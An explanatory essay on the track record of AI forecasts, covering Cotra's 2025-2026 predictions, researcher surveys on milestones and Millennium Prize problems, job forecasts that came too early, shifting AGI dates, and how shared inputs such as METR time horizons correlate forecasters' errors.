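In December 2024, Cotra registered predictions for 2025. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected leading AI companies to reach annualized revenue of $17 billion, but they reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the starting figure she was given, $4.5 billion. A friend thought it should have been $6.4 billion, which at her growth rate would have given a forecast of about $24 billion.

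On January 14, 2026, she published medians for the end of the year:

- **Time horizon:** 24 hours at 50 percent success, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.
- **Revenue:** $110 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined.
- **FrontierMath:** about 80 percent on the first three tiers.
- **Full automation of AI research:** a 10 percent chance. She counted research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

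Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes Cotra's forecasts for software engineering as "much too conservative", her own view by March. Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, had come out only two and a half months after the previous record holder. It solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if one that long could be measured.

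The January forecast was too low and the March one may have been slightly too high. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September was already at the edge of the January forecast's range. Doubling every 3.6 months from there gives roughly 80 hours at the end of the year. METR changed its tasks in between, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Cotra had also listed five things AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. She had expected to be wrong about one of the five, so this miss isn't evidence of poor calibration.

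She kept her estimate for full automation at 10 percent, but wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule out its happening soon.

### Milestones from surveys of researchers

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and winning at the video game *Angry Birds*. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with events about seven years later and found that the researchers had neither underestimated nor overestimated progress overall. Their forecasts for particular tasks were less accurate. AI was already writing high-school essays but couldn't yet fold laundry or win at *Angry Birds*.

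Researchers in the 2022 survey did much worse on some milestones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts predicted AI would take years to write a high-school history essay, or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months of the survey. The 2016 survey's good overall result doesn't rule out errors like these, because forecasts can be right on average even when many are years too early or too late. A score taken after seven years is also a weak test of forecasts for milestones that researchers expected after 20 or 30, since those milestones may have arrived early but can't yet be late.

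The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

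The result favors a forecaster who gave it a 70 percent chance over one who gave it 7 percent by a factor of ten. But one event can't prove that the 7 percent forecast was unreasonable, because things with a 7 percent chance do happen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

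### Forecasts that were too early

The best-known forecasts that failed in the other direction were about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still working, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. AI was improving quickly on image-recognition tests, and reading scans is the part of a radiologist's job most like those tests. Radiologists also do other work, and a hospital can use AI to help them read more scans instead of replacing them.

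Many people who worked on self-driving cars thought they would be widespread years ago. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the cars were still "nowhere near done". Few were on the road, and people in remote centers helped the ones that seemed to drive alone. Waymo has published data suggesting that its cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas they serve, but replacing drivers everywhere has proved much harder than driving well in selected cities.

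AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Hinton's forecast, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most, so its 20 percent success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general.

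Amodei made his prediction in March 2025 and expected it to come true within three to six months. He later said it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, judged in late 2025 that it hadn't. He also thought the prediction was a poor measure of progress. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code by then, but staff said it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

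Most of the forecasts that predicted dates that were too early were about AI replacing people in whole jobs, while most of those that were too late were about tests and clearly defined problems. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for the recent record would therefore make some of them too early, as Hinton's was. AGI, as most forecasters define it, requires progress on both.

AI's longer history doesn't show constant overoptimism either. Muehlhauser read many of the original predictions and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

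### Dates for AGI

None of these results shows which forecast date for AGI is right. The 2016 survey gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI, as the survey defined it, didn't arrive by then. That outcome is consistent with the survey's forecast, which implied a 90 percent chance of it, but it fits a forecast of 1 percent slightly better. In 2015 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. He was correct, but that doesn't help choose between 2030 and 2100.

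Anthropic's forecast is one of the few that can be checked soon. In March 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, or the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. He gave the forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

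Greenblatt also worked out that, on the way, AI would usually have to complete engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person a day, with the length rising from a day in March 2026 to two weeks by June and many months by September. He assumed that horizons on such work are half as long as on METR's tests, so GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September would correspond to about 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That is between his milestones for March and June. But the trend he used to argue against Anthropic's forecast was also too slow. It implied a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, which AI had already passed.

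Other forecasters have also changed their dates. At the start of 2025 the Metaculus forecast for a strong form of AGI was July 2031, and a year later it was November 2033. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from running them for longer on each question. Companies didn't have enough chips to keep increasing that time at the same pace, so many analysts expected slower progress in 2026. Wiblin wasn't sure they were right, because companies had found something new to scale up each time an earlier method stopped producing gains. METR's doubling time then got shorter, which suggests that progress sped up.

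Superforecasters' estimates moved further, over a longer period. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 50 percent chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Their 2026 median was 2047, but for a differently defined system, so the gap between the two dates is not an exact measure of the change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, within nine months experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of how important AI will be in 2040. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but if the date moves by years after each surprise, it was probably less well supported than it seemed.

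### Whether agreement between methods is confirmation

If separate methods give the same date, that is better evidence than any one method could provide. In 2015 Muehlhauser found it interesting that simple extrapolations of computer hardware agreed closely with what experts expected, but he warned that the two weren't fully independent. Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts had been well known for years and may have strongly influenced the experts' survey answers. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence that the hardware forecasts are right.

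The published predictions collected at the time had a similar weakness. About 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems too soon without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident. Forecasters can therefore agree because they share a sense of what sounds reasonable.

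The agreement was also fairly loose. The median estimate from the most-cited AI scientists was 2050. The hardware estimates that Muehlhauser listed ranged from about 2019 to 2087, so nearly any expert answer would have been consistent with at least one of them. Hanson asked researchers how far their subfields had come, and his method gave dates centuries later.

Today's forecasts share even more inputs. Crox started with Davidson's model, Davidson took his requirement for AGI from Cotra, and Cotra took the brain's computing rate from Carlsmith. Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and Cotra, who now works at METR, have all relied on METR's time horizons. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, all their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

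A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* forecasts typically misses by *s* years, and the errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of the forecasts then typically misses by

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

If three forecasts each typically miss by ten years and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by 5.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average typically misses by 9.3 years, so the second and third forecasts add almost no accuracy. Nobody knows the correlation for AGI forecasts, because estimating it would require a record of their past errors, and there isn't one.
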